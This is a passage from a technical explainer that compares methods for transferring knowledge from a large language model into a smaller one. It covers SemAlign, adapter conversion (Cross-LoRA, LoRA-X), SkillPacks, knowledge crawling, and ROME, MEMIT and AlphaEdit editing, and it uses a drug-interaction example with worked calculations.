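For the conversion, Gu and colleagues compute a direction for every token in the vocabulary. It is the hidden state that comes closest to giving that token a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, and the computation takes about ten seconds on an A100 graphics card. Each model gets its own set of directions, and direction *i* belongs to the same token in both. The donor's hidden state *h* then has one coefficient per token, the cosine of the angle between *h* and the token's direction $s_i$. Adding up the recipient's directions $s'_i$ with the same coefficients gives the converted state:

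$$a_i=\cos(h,s_i),\qquad \tilde h=\sum_i a_i\,s'_i$$

A small example has a vocabulary of three words, "CYP2C9", "CYP2C19" and "aspirin". The donor has width three, and its directions for the words are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). After "fluconazole inhibits", its hidden state is (4, 3, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the words coefficients of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The recipient has width two, and its directions for the same words are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). Applying the coefficients to these directions gives the converted state, 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.16, 0.48).

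In the recipient's space, this state has a cosine of 0.92 with "CYP2C9" and 0.86 with "CYP2C19". The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.06. Gu and colleagues say that the conversion preserves meaning because both models use the same coefficients. That would hold exactly only if the recipient's directions were all at right angles to each other, which is impossible for 32,000 directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The conversion can even change the order. If the coefficients are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and the second and third words share a direction at right angles to the first, the converted state points more towards those two words than towards the first.

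Gu and colleagues tested the idea by decomposing a hidden state and reconstructing it within a single model. The reconstruction pointed in nearly the same direction as the original at every layer. This is weak evidence that the directions used in the decomposition carry word meanings in the model's middle layers, because 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would also give an expected cosine of about 0.94 between the reconstruction and the original.

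### How much of SemAlign is ordinary training

The recipient in these experiments is Llama-2 7B Chat. SemAlign used the same number of training examples as the two adapters that Tan and colleagues tested without a donor.

| Recipient | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.20 | 16.07 | 14.05 | 17.80 |
| Plain adapter, no donor | 49.73 | 26.51 | 14.22 | 15.60 |
| PiSSA adapter, no donor | 49.77 | 29.32 | 16.26 | 21.40 |
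| SemAlign, 13B donor | 50.30 | 19.21 | 17.34 | 18.78 |
| (The 13B donor itself) | 52.90 | 20.55 | 18.75 | 19.20 |

On MMLU, SemAlign scored 6.10 points above the untrained recipient, and the plain adapter scored 5.53 points above it. The donor may therefore have contributed about half a point, based on a single run.

Gu and colleagues judge the methods by how close the recipient's scores are to its donor's. SemAlign's scores differed from the donor's by 1.44 points on average, and Seeking's by 3.92. But this measure also penalizes a recipient for outscoring its donor. Nearly half of Seeking's distance comes from GSM8K, where it scored 28.23 and the donor scored 20.55. By average score, SemAlign (26.41) is behind both Seeking (28.47) and PiSSA (29.19).

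The low GSM8K score suggests that the donor influences the recipient. Training without a donor raised the recipient's score to 26.51, well above the donor's, while SemAlign left it just below the donor's. We would expect that result if the recipient learned to imitate a donor that is mediocre at math.

Changing the donor gives better evidence. The recipient scored 20.12% on HumanEval with CodeLlama as donor, compared with 17.34% with the ordinary 13B chat model. CodeLlama itself scores 47.56%. On MBPP, the same change of donor raised the recipient's score from 18.78% to 22.35%. Both scores with CodeLlama as donor are also above PiSSA's. Seeking and LaTen gained little or nothing from the same code donors, so this is the first result in which a more skilled donor clearly produced a better recipient. The gain is still small. The recipient closed 18% of the gap to CodeLlama on HumanEval, and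 it scored slightly lower, at 19.46%, when the donor was WizardCoder, a stronger model that scores 56.71%.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from SemAlign's use of hidden states, because its training objective has a second part. In the October 2025 version, that part pushes the recipient's final token scores towards the correct answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. In the later revision, it pushes the recipient's output probabilities towards the donor's, which is online distillation. Neither version includes a run without the hidden-state part.

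Even the hidden-state part of the method can be close to distillation. Gu and colleagues illustrate it with the last layer of each model, where a state written as coefficients on tokens is closely related to the donor's output scores. Separating the effects would require training the same adapter on the same examples twice, once with only the donor's output probabilities and once with a hidden-state target added at a middle layer. If adding the target didn't improve the score, training on output probabilities alone would be enough.

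### Learned linear maps

Multiplied out, SemAlign's conversion is a single matrix that depends only on the two vocabularies. One can also learn such a matrix from examples. Run both models on the same texts, collect the donor's hidden states $x_t$ and the recipient's $y_t$ at the same token positions, and find the matrix that best turns one into the other:

$$M=\arg\min_M\sum_t\lVert Mx_t-y_t\rVert^2$$

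For a Llama-2 13B donor and a 7B recipient, *M* has 4,096 × 5,120 entries, or about 21 million. Determining them all requires at least 5,120 token positions. The models also need the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or some way of matching their token positions.

A fitted map works only for concepts that appear in the texts. Take the rotated models from the section on cutting weights, in which the donor has fluconazole at (1, 0) and terbinafine at (0, 1) and the recipient has them at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the texts mention only terbinafine, the smallest matrix that fits them perfectly is

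$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

This sends terbinafine to the right place but fluconazole to (0, 0), so the information about fluconazole is lost. Texts for a drug-interaction patch would have to cover the drugs, which a general sample of Wikipedia may not do.

Model stitching uses such a map to join two networks. The lower layers of one model process the text, the map converts the hidden states, and the upper layers of the other model produce the output. Both models stay frozen while the map is trained. Researchers use stitching to test whether two networks represent their inputs in compatible ways. It can't serve as a patch, because the joined model still runs the donor's lower layers for every query, but it could be a useful preliminary test. If a stitched model answers "CYP2C9" when the recipient alone doesn't, and the texts used to fit the map never stated the fact,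 then the recipient's upper layers can use what the donor's lower layers supply.

The same map can transfer a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. The usual method is to average the hidden states separately over prompts where the model refuses a request and prompts where it complies, then subtract one average from the other. Multiplying the donor's vector by *M* gives a vector for the recipient.

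A fixed steering vector suits a behaviour that should apply to many prompts, such as refusal or a formal tone. It doesn't suit a factual association, which should affect the output only when the text is about a particular subject. In the first section's toy model, neuron 1 adds 4.5 to the score for CYP2C9 only when the text is about fluconazole. A steering vector would add the same 4.5 on every prompt, so after "terbinafine inhibits", CYP2C9 would tie with the correct answer, CYP2D6.

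### Matching neurons by optimal transport

The matching in *Transport and Merge* starts from the two models' activations on the same texts. For every coordinate *i* of a recipient layer and *j* of a donor layer, the cost of a match is one minus the correlation between their activations:

$$C_{ij}=1-\rho(x_i,y_j)$$

Two coordinates that rise and fall together have zero mismatch. Optimal transport then finds a table *Q* of non-negative weights that keeps the total mismatch low while using every coordinate equally. An extra term spreads the weights out, so one recipient coordinate can draw on several donor coordinates.

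This would repair the toy model from the first section, in which the recipient stores terbinafine in its first coordinate and fluconazole in its second. On texts about the two drugs, the donor's first coordinate correlates with the recipient's second, so *Q* matches them. If the weights for each coordinate are scaled to sum to 1, neuron 1's key changes from (1, −1, 0, 0) to (−1, 1, 0, 0). The neuron then responds to the recipient's state for fluconazole, (0.5, 2, 0, 0), with the correct strength of 1.5.

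Matching would not repair the rotated model above, because the recipient's first coordinate for terbinafine is −0.6, and no mixture of the donor's coordinates with non-negative weights can produce that value. Matching suits the neurons inside a feed-forward layer better. The activation function there acts on each neuron separately, so rotating them would change the model's answers.

Layers get the same treatment. The total cost of matching two layers goes into a second transport problem, whose solution *P* gives the share of each donor layer *j* in each recipient layer ℓ. The new recipient weights are

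$$W'_\ell=W_\ell+\alpha D_\ell\odot\Big(\sum_j P_{\ell j}\,Q^{\mathrm{out}}_{\ell j}\,W^{\mathrm{donor}}_j\,(Q^{\mathrm{in}}_{\ell j})^\top-W_\ell\Big)$$

where α sets the strength of the replacement and *D* restricts it to chosen neurons. Read from right to left, the product in the middle turns the recipient's input into donor coordinates, applies the donor's weights, and turns the result back.

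The choice of neurons looks risky for a patch. *D* selects the neurons most active in the recipient on the matching texts, and the formula overwrites part of their weights. The recipient may well rely on those neurons most. A patch that must leave other answers unchanged would do better to use idle neurons or add new ones.

Matching is also less reliable for rare facts. If few of the texts mention fluconazole, a neuron that responds only to this drug is inactive on nearly all of them, and its correlations are mostly noise. Chance also produces matches between unrelated neurons. With 100 texts and 5,120 donor coordinates unrelated to a given recipient coordinate, the highest correlation would still be roughly 0.35.

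The low-resource languages in *Transport and Merge* include Cantonese, Malaysian and Thai. The experiments have an optional training stage that freezes the transferred part and adjusts the recipient's original weights. According to the paper, this consistently beats training the recipient alone under the same conditions. The tests measure performance on whole languages and domains, so a model could score higher because it handles Thai better, without having gained any new facts.

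### Projecting an adapter into another model

An adapter trained for one model is a change to that model's weights, in that model's coordinates. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, proposed a way to convert it without any data or training. For each donor matrix $W_s$ with an adapter $\Delta W_s$, and the corresponding recipient matrix $W_t$, they proceed as follows:

1. Apply SVD to both matrices and keep the first 320 pieces. This gives the output directions $U_s$ and $U_t$ and the input directions $V_s$ and $V_t$.
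2. Find the matrix $P_U$ that brings $P_UU_s$ as close as possible to $U_t$, and the matrix $P_V$ that does the same for the input directions. Call the results $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$.
3. Project the adapter onto these directions:

$$\Delta W_t=\tilde U\tilde U^\top\,\Delta W_s\,\tilde V\tilde V^\top$$

The second step does less than it seems to. The columns of $U_s$ have length 1 and are at right angles, so $U_s^\top U_s$ is the identity matrix. Choosing $P_U=U_tU_s^\top$ therefore gives $P_UU_s=U_t$ exactly. The same goes for the input side, and the formula reduces to

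$$\Delta W_t=U_tU_t^\top\,\Delta W_s\,V_tV_t^\top$$

The donor's directions no longer appear in the result, so the formula doesn't change coordinates but only removes the parts of the original adapter that lie outside the recipient's 320 strongest directions. The formula also can't apply to matrices of different sizes, because $U_t^\top$ and $\Delta W_s$ then can't be multiplied, even though the method is meant to convert adapters between such models.

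A formula that does fit would read the adapter's coefficients in the donor's directions and rebuild it from the recipient's:

$$\Delta W_t=U_t\,(U_s^\top\,\Delta W_s\,V_s)\,V_t^\top$$

In the example of two models with swapped coordinates, an adapter key of (1, 0) responds to fluconazole in the donor. The recipient's direction for fluconazole is (0, 1). If that is also the recipient's strongest direction, plain projection onto it turns the key into (0, 0), while the second formula gives the correct key, (0, 1). The second formula works here only because fluconazole's direction is the strongest in both models. If the recipient's strongest direction were the one for terbinafine, the formula would attach the adapter to the wrong drug.

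Projecting an adapter from 3,072 dimensions onto 320 could lose most of it. Xia and colleagues argue that the projection loses almost nothing, because 320 is far more than the adapter's rank of 16. But the rank only counts the adapter's directions, and all 16 could lie outside the 320 dimensions that the projection keeps. If the two models' coordinates were unrelated, the projection would keep about a tenth of the adapter's squared size on each side, or about 1% in total.

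### What the converted adapters gained

Xia and colleagues tested four recipient models from three families on four multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy contain school science questions, OpenBookQA also covers science, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. They compared each converted adapter with one trained directly on the recipient. The table shows the average change in percentage points over the four tests.

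| Recipient | Adapter trained on the recipient | Converted adapter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +1.47 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.58 | +0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.37 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.95 | +0.18 |
| Average | +0.84 | +0.48 |

The converted adapters therefore achieved a little over half the gain of the trained ones. (Xia and colleagues state average relative gains of 0.848% and 0.976%, which would make the two nearly equal, but their individual results work out at 0.67% and 1.32%.)

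Two of the sixteen results, both on ARC-Challenge, account for nearly four-fifths of the total gain. Gemma's score rose from 71.44 to 75.20 and LLaMA's from 68.38 to 70.65. Gemma answered about 40 more questions correctly, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven of the other scores changed by 0.02 points or less, as would be expected if projection had removed most of the adapter.

The trained adapters were also easy to match. Three of the sixteen made the recipient worse. Xia and colleagues trained them with a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate Gu and colleagues used for most of their tests. A higher rate might have made the trained adapters considerably harder to match.

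Cross-LoRA includes one useful control, which resized the adapter from Qwen2.5-1.5B to fit LLaMA-3.2-3B without any projection. On ARC-Challenge, resizing alone left the score slightly below the unpatched model's, so projection made the difference there. On ARC-Easy, resizing alone gave 0.60 of the 0.71 points that the full method gained. A random adapter of the same size would have been a good second control, since random changes to weights can also raise scores.

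A larger donor didn't help either. The adapter from Qwen2.5-1.5B raised LLaMA's average over three tests by 1.66%, while the one from Qwen2.5-3B lowered it by 0.20%. Xia and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the models' designs are, but these two donors have nearly the same design.

### Training an adapter that is easier to move

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, accept that projection discards whatever lies outside the chosen directions, so they train the adapter to stay inside them. They apply SVD to the donor's matrix, freeze the directions, and let training change only the first 320 singular values:

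$$\Delta W_s=\tilde U_s\,\Delta\Sigma\,\tilde V_s^\top$$

Here $\Delta\Sigma$ is diagonal, so the adapter has just 320 trainable parameters per matrix. The method transfers the adapter by projecting it onto the recipient's directions, but only where the two models' directions overlap enough.

Most of the tests were on image generators. For a "blue fire" style, the transferred adapter scored 0.307 on a measure of image quality and agreement with the prompt, compared with 0.296 for an adapter trained on the recipient. With ordinary LoRA at rank 32, the same score fell from 0.315 to 0.247 after the transfer.

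Farhadzadeh and colleagues also tried copying the changes in the singular values straight into the recipient, pairing the values in order. For this pair of models, the score dropped to 0.124. For another pair, it fell only from 0.300 to 0.296. The order of the singular values is therefore an unreliable way to match directions, which is a problem for any conversion that depends on it, including the repaired Cross-LoRA formula.

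In the language experiment, they moved an adapter between two checkpoints of TinyLlama, saved after 3 trillion and 2.5 trillion training tokens. The transferred adapter did slightly better at writing chatbot prompts than one trained on the recipient. Two checkpoints of the same model share most of their coordinates, so this result is little evidence of how well adapters transfer between models of different sizes.

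The design that makes LoRA-X easy to move also makes it poorly suited to carrying new facts. For example, if a matrix links input 1 to output 1 with strength 3, and input 2 to output 2 with strength 1, LoRA-X can strengthen or weaken either link. But it can't link input 1 to output 2, because that needs an entry off the diagonal. Farhadzadeh and colleagues describe the aim as amplifying or weakening existing features. That is often enough for a painting style, but if the donor has no link from fluconazole to CYP2C9, this kind of adapter can't add one to a matrix. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also mention a version with a full $\Delta\Sigma$, which could create new links between the kept directions.

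### Retraining on generated text

Trans-LoRA, a method from 2024, trains a new adapter for the recipient instead of converting weights. The training data are synthetic examples of the task, generated by the donor and its adapter. Xia and colleagues say the method works across model families but is about as slow as training the original adapter. They also note that the synthetic examples may not resemble the original data. According to Farhadzadeh and colleagues, the method also needs a small part of the original data.

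This approach transfers a fact only if it appears in the generated text. An adapter trained on thousands of drug interactions might generate examples about warfarin and aspirin but never mention fluconazole. However, someone can read the examples and add the missing ones, which is impossible with a projected matrix. If the hospital still has its original drug-interaction text, it can train the small model on that instead. Converting an adapter is most useful when the original data is gone or its owner can't share it, though an adapter from an outside source may carry unwanted changes.

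Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks*, also begin with generated text. The donors answer questions, and the recipient trains all of its weights on the answers. It then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, a technique called direct preference optimisation. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gives the change, which Du and colleagues compress in three ways:

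- In the token embeddings and the output matrix, they keep only the largest changes.
- In the attention and feed-forward layers, they keep the largest SVD pieces, with a more generous allowance for the feed-forward layers, which suffered most from compression.
- They store the more important pieces with more bits per number.

The result is a SkillPack, about a tenth the size of the recipient model. The base weights don't change, so removing a pack restores the original model. A small router can pick one of several packs for each query.

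With Llama-3.1-8B as the recipient and four stronger donors, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 48.7 to 56.0. Half of that gain came from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. The recipient's score there rose from 28.3 to 64.8. Scores rose less on the exams that depend most on stored knowledge: by 1.6 and 2.5 points on two revised versions of MMLU, and by 4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. So the packs mostly taught the recipient to answer in a way the judge prefers.

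Another experiment comes closer to a domain patch. Du and colleagues took three versions of LLaMA-7B, one trained further on biomedicine, one on finance and one on law, and compressed the changes from that training into packs. The "Specialist" column in the table combines each model's score in its own domain.

| Domain | Base model | Specialist | Base model with packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 44.2 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
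| Finance | 58.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Law | 34.2 | 38.5 | 38.2 |

The packs keep nearly all of the specialists' gains while adding 30% to the size of one model. Keeping the domains separate also matters, since the finance specialist scored 43.7 on biomedicine, below the base model. The experiment shows that a domain patch can be compact and removable, but it did not use a larger model, so whether a larger donor can supply such a patch remains untested here.

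A SkillPack is also specific to one recipient model. Using it on a different model would require training again or converting it, and conversion raises the same difficulties as it does for adapters.

### What each method needs

None of these methods has a published test of whether a specific fact transferred from the large model to the small one. They differ in what the two models must have in common.

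| Method | What it needs | What its tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| SemAlign | The same vocabulary, and questions with answers; tested only within the Llama-2 family | Exams, maths and code |
| *Transport and Merge* | A small set of texts for both models; their shapes may differ | Low-resource languages and specialised domains |
| Cross-LoRA | Both base models' weights and a finished adapter, but no data; families and tokenizers may differ | Science and common-sense questions |
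| LoRA-X | An adapter trained in its special form, and closely related models | Image styles and writing prompts |
| Trans-LoRA | Generated examples and a little original data; families may differ | Tasks |
| SkillPacks | Text generated by the donors; families may differ | Exams, maths, code and chat, and three domains without a larger donor |

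## Asking the large model for facts and writing them into the small one

Trans-LoRA and SkillPacks use text to carry knowledge between models, but only as training data. A stricter approach is to query the donor for one fact at a time. If the donor completes "fluconazole inhibits" with "CYP2C9", someone can record the answer, check it, and install it in the recipient with a targeted change to its weights. Only the statement passes between the models, and the recipient's own activations determine how to store it. The two models' internal spaces therefore don't need to be matched, and the donor can be a closed model available only through a paid service.

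This method transfers only the facts that someone thinks to ask the large model about. The small model can also take only a limited number of edits before it loses edited facts or stops working properly.

### Questioning the donor

The simplest way to get a fact from the large model is to have it fill in a blank. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) describes turning a subject and a relation into a sentence with the object missing, then taking the word to which the model gives the highest probability. The result depends on the wording, so the paper also uses known subject-object pairs to learn better prompts. Taking only the top word fails when a relation has several objects. For example, one word can't name all three enzymes that fluconazole inhibits. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) therefore asks GPT-3 for the whole set of objects, with a prompt designed for each relation.

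Both methods need a list of subjects to ask about. GPTKB, a more recent method, builds the list as it goes:

1. Start with one subject and ask the donor for everything it knows about it, as triples (subject, relation, object).
2. Have the donor pick out the objects that are named entities.
3. Ask about each of those in turn, and repeat.
4. Consolidate the collected triples at the end.

If the crawl starts from fluconazole, it may return "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9". The crawl then uses CYP2C9 as a subject and may return "CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin". Together, these two facts explain the rise in warfarin.

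Crawling a large model for facts is cheap. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the first run, which started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush, drew 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours for $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) spent $14,000 on 100 million triples from the stronger GPT-4.1. At that rate, 10,000 drug facts would cost $1.40. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) reports that earlier crawls limited to books or landmarks found hundreds of thousands of triples per domain. A large model can therefore supply more facts than anyone can install in a small one.

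A crawl still misses some of the large model's knowledge. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) points out that a better prompt might have drawn out more, so the crawl gives only a lower bound on that knowledge. The crawl's output also includes the large model's errors, in the same format as the correct facts.

### Filtering the answers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline with typical filtering steps. They had ChatGPT write a short press release about each of several thousand made-up facts, then extracted triples from the text. They kept a triple only if its subject and object were both named entities, and dropped it if its sentence embedding was too similar to that of an earlier triple.

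These filters remove clutter but don't check whether a triple is true. The similarity filter could also delete useful medical facts. For example, it might treat "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" and "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C19" as duplicates because they differ by one character. A drug patch needs to be checked against an outside source, such as the FDA's table of inhibitors. Asking the donor the same question in several phrasings would also catch some unstable answers, but not errors it repeats consistently.

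Poorly extracted triples can make an edit fail. Wu and colleagues used MEMIT, an editing method explained below, to install the facts in Llama-2 7B. With the original, clean triples, the model preferred the new answer to its old one for 91.65% of facts. This fell to 22.70% with triples that ChatGPT had extracted from the press releases, and to 19.45% with triples from a standard extraction program. Wu and colleagues explain that MEMIT uses the triple's subject to find where to write, so a badly extracted subject sends the edit to the wrong place. Asking the donor for triples directly is therefore safer than having it write prose and extracting them afterwards.

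It also makes sense to test the small model and skip the facts it already gets right, because every unnecessary edit disturbs its weights further.

### Writing one fact with ROME

ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues built on causal tracing, changes one matrix, *W*, in one feed-forward layer. They treat the whole layer as one memory, so "key" and "value" here mean something different from the vectors of a single neuron. The key *k* is the list of all the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject's name. The value *v* is the output that the layer should produce there. The columns of *W* are the neurons' output vectors, so *Wk* is the layer's current output.

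For the running example, the method works like this:

1. Run the recipient on about 50 short random texts that end in "fluconazole". Record the activations at the last token and average them to get *k*.
2. Search by gradient descent for an output *v* that makes the recipient predict "CYP2C9" after "fluconazole inhibits". A penalty keeps its predictions after "fluconazole is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats fluconazole as a drug.
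3. Change *W* so that *k* produces *v*.

The last step has an exact solution. Let $r=v-Wk$ be the missing part of the output and Δ the change to *W*. The edit has to satisfy $\Delta k=r$, and many matrices do. ROME takes the one that disturbs the layer's response to its old keys $k_1,\dots,k_n$ the least. The total disturbance is

$$\sum_i\lVert\Delta k_i\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top),\qquad C=\sum_i k_ik_i^\top$$

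Minimising this under the condition $\Delta k=r$ gives $\Delta C=a\,k^\top$ for some vector *a*, and therefore $\Delta=a\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$. Putting that back into the condition gives $a=r/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$. The new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so the method is called rank-one. Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody has a list of all the old keys.

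The formula also shows how much of the edit reaches another subject. For a neighbouring key $k'$, the layer's output changes by *r* times the ratio

$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

For example, a layer with two neurons might give fluconazole the key (0.6, 0.8) and terbinafine the key (1, 0). If *C* is the identity matrix, the ratio is 0.6. An edit that adds 4.5 to the score of CYP2C9 for fluconazole then also adds 2.7 to its score for terbinafine, which is a serious failure of locality.

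Now suppose that ordinary text activates the first neuron much more strongly than the second, so that *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Then $C^{-1}k$ is (0.067, 0.8) and $k^\top C^{-1}k$ is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The ratio falls to 0.067/0.68, or about 10%, and terbinafine gets an unwanted push of only 0.44, because most of the change is now to the second neuron, which the old facts use less.

An edit has to leak to reach paraphrases and translations of the fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used the same ratio to measure how much of an English edit reaches the same fact in other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) found that edits carried over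 between English and Catalan much better when the subject's name had the same tokens in both. Catalan drops the final "e" of "fluconazole", so an edit about the drug may not carry over well, and a clinic that keeps notes in both languages should install the fact in each.

### Writing thousands of facts with MEMIT

Applying ROME repeatedly doesn't work for long, because each edit disturbs the ones before it. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to write many facts at once. The new keys become the columns of a matrix $K_1$, and the missing outputs the columns of *R*. Instead of forcing every new output to be exact, MEMIT minimises the combined error on the old and new facts, which gives

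$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\,(C+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Whoever runs MEMIT has to choose the scale of *C*, which sets how much the old facts count. In the two-neuron example with *C* equal to the identity, MEMIT would make only half of the intended change for fluconazole. If the old facts counted a tenth as much, it would make 91% of the change. In both cases, the leakage to terbinafine would be 60% of the change made for fluconazole.

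MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so that none of them has to change much. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the needed change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The method recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because a change in one layer affects all the later ones.

The list can't contain two objects for the same subject and relation. For drug facts, this means "fluconazole inhibits" can't be paired with CYP2C9 in one entry and CYP2C19 in another. One way around this is to put the enzyme in the prompt, as in "the effect of fluconazole on CYP2C9 is", with "inhibition" as the object. The edits also work in only one direction, so a recipient that should answer "which drugs inhibit CYP2C9?" needs separate edits with the enzyme as the subject.

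The tests used CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, so that the model wouldn't have learned the "facts" beforehand. After MEMIT had written 10,000 of them into GPT-J in one pass, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of the facts and 88.6% of their paraphrases. Its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied one fact at a time, worked well up to 10 facts and began to fail at 32. After 10,000, the model scored about 50% on all three measures, which is no better than chance because each measure compares the probabilities of two answers.

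MEMIT probably succeeds partly because it writes all the facts in a single pass. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it on GPT-J one fact at a time, and the score on neighbouring facts declined steadily. When a patch needs new facts, it may be safer to write the complete updated list into the unpatched small model than to add edits on top of old ones.

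### Protecting old knowledge with AlphaEdit

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys don't use. They build a projection matrix *P* that removes every other direction, and write the new facts with

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that a new batch doesn't undo them, and the identity matrix *I* keeps the change small.

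In the two-neuron example, protecting terbinafine's key (1, 0) leaves only the second direction available for the edit. Fluconazole's key shrinks from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). To deliver the full change, the edit has to multiply *r* by the row (0, 1.25), since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The edit then adds nothing to terbinafine's output. It is a quarter larger than ROME's edit with *C* as the identity, and it would have to be larger still if the two keys were more alike. For a fluconazole key of (0.96, 0.28), it would have to be about 3.6 times as large as ROME's.

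Fang and colleagues prove that such an edit leaves the protected knowledge unchanged. However, they estimate the old keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and the proof doesn't cover knowledge outside that sample. The sampled keys also use nearly every direction at least slightly, so the method treats a direction as unused if its measured use (an eigenvalue) is below 0.01. An edit can therefore still affect the sampled facts slightly.

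In practice, AlphaEdit preserves much more than its predecessors, but not everything. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer for 98.9% of edited facts, compared with 65.65% with MEMIT. The score on neighbouring subjects still fell from 89.48% to 67.88%.

### How many facts a small model can take

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", repeated these tests and added smaller models. The table shows the results after 2,000 edits.

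| Recipient | New answer preferred, before | New answer preferred, after | Neighbours correct, before | Neighbours correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.25 | 91.70 | 85.12 | 59.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 87.14 | 66.46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.65 | 99.80 | 84.01 | 79.97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.80 | 45.25 | 86.08 | 55.24 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.35 | 48.85 | 54.46 | 49.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.80 | 99.25 | 89.48 | 68.96 |

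The model's design matters more here than its size. Editing preserved neighbouring facts better in a 3B Qwen model than in an 8B Llama model, while the method failed on Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the method fails on Gemma 2 because the model rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, so the recipient never receives the vector the edit was designed to produce. On Phi-3, the test gave nearly random results even before editing.

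At 5,000 edits, all four models had fallen to 48–49% on the new facts, with the scores for paraphrases and neighbours also near 50%. These scores look like random choice, as with ROME at 10,000, rather than a sign that half of the facts survived. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.83% and Llama 3 8B at 69.35%, while Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-2 XL stayed near 48%. Accumulated damage shouldn't repair itself, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an error in the evaluation. The sudden drop at 5,000 could also be an evaluation error.

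Their other tests still make a limit in the thousands plausible. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score declined steadily after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits, from about 0.6 to near 0.1 at 10,000. Llama 3.2 3B's score on BoolQ, the reading test, collapsed after the first few thousand edits. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text while the scores for the new facts looked fine, though a fault in the published code may partly explain this.

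A model can break much earlier than that. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested five combinations of model and method with 1,000 edits each. Three fell to chance on MMLU, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 62.75% to 27.50%, and MEMIT on Mistral 7B. MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.50%. In all five, the share of successful edits stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. Suresh and Hariharan didn't measure general ability, so their excellent result for the 3B Qwen model doesn't show that the model remained usable. Anand estimated the old keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection.

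Medical facts seem harder to accumulate than the short statements in CounterFact. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested edits to medical knowledge in 3B and 8B Llama models and a 7B Qwen model, and found that performance declined within the first 100 edits. MEMIT got worse quickly, and LoRA adapters trained on one fact after another scored close to zero after 50 to 100 edits. AlphaEdit did best, but its performance after 100 edits was only moderate.

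In a test of the program *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a single ROME edit that placed China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fifty-fold. This is a known fault of ROME when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. A longer name such as "fluconazole" should not trigger it.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the slower kind of collapse to repeated edits distorting the largest SVD pieces of the edited matrices, on which the model's general abilities depend. Its remedy, REVIVE, filters out the parts of each edit that interfere with those pieces. The paper reports that general abilities then survive large numbers of edits.

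On this evidence, a few hundred short facts are a reasonable first target for a small model with a few billion parameters, and 2,000 are possible in some models. Neither number is safe without a test of the model's general ability, and a hospital should expect less from medical statements.

### The same facts by other means

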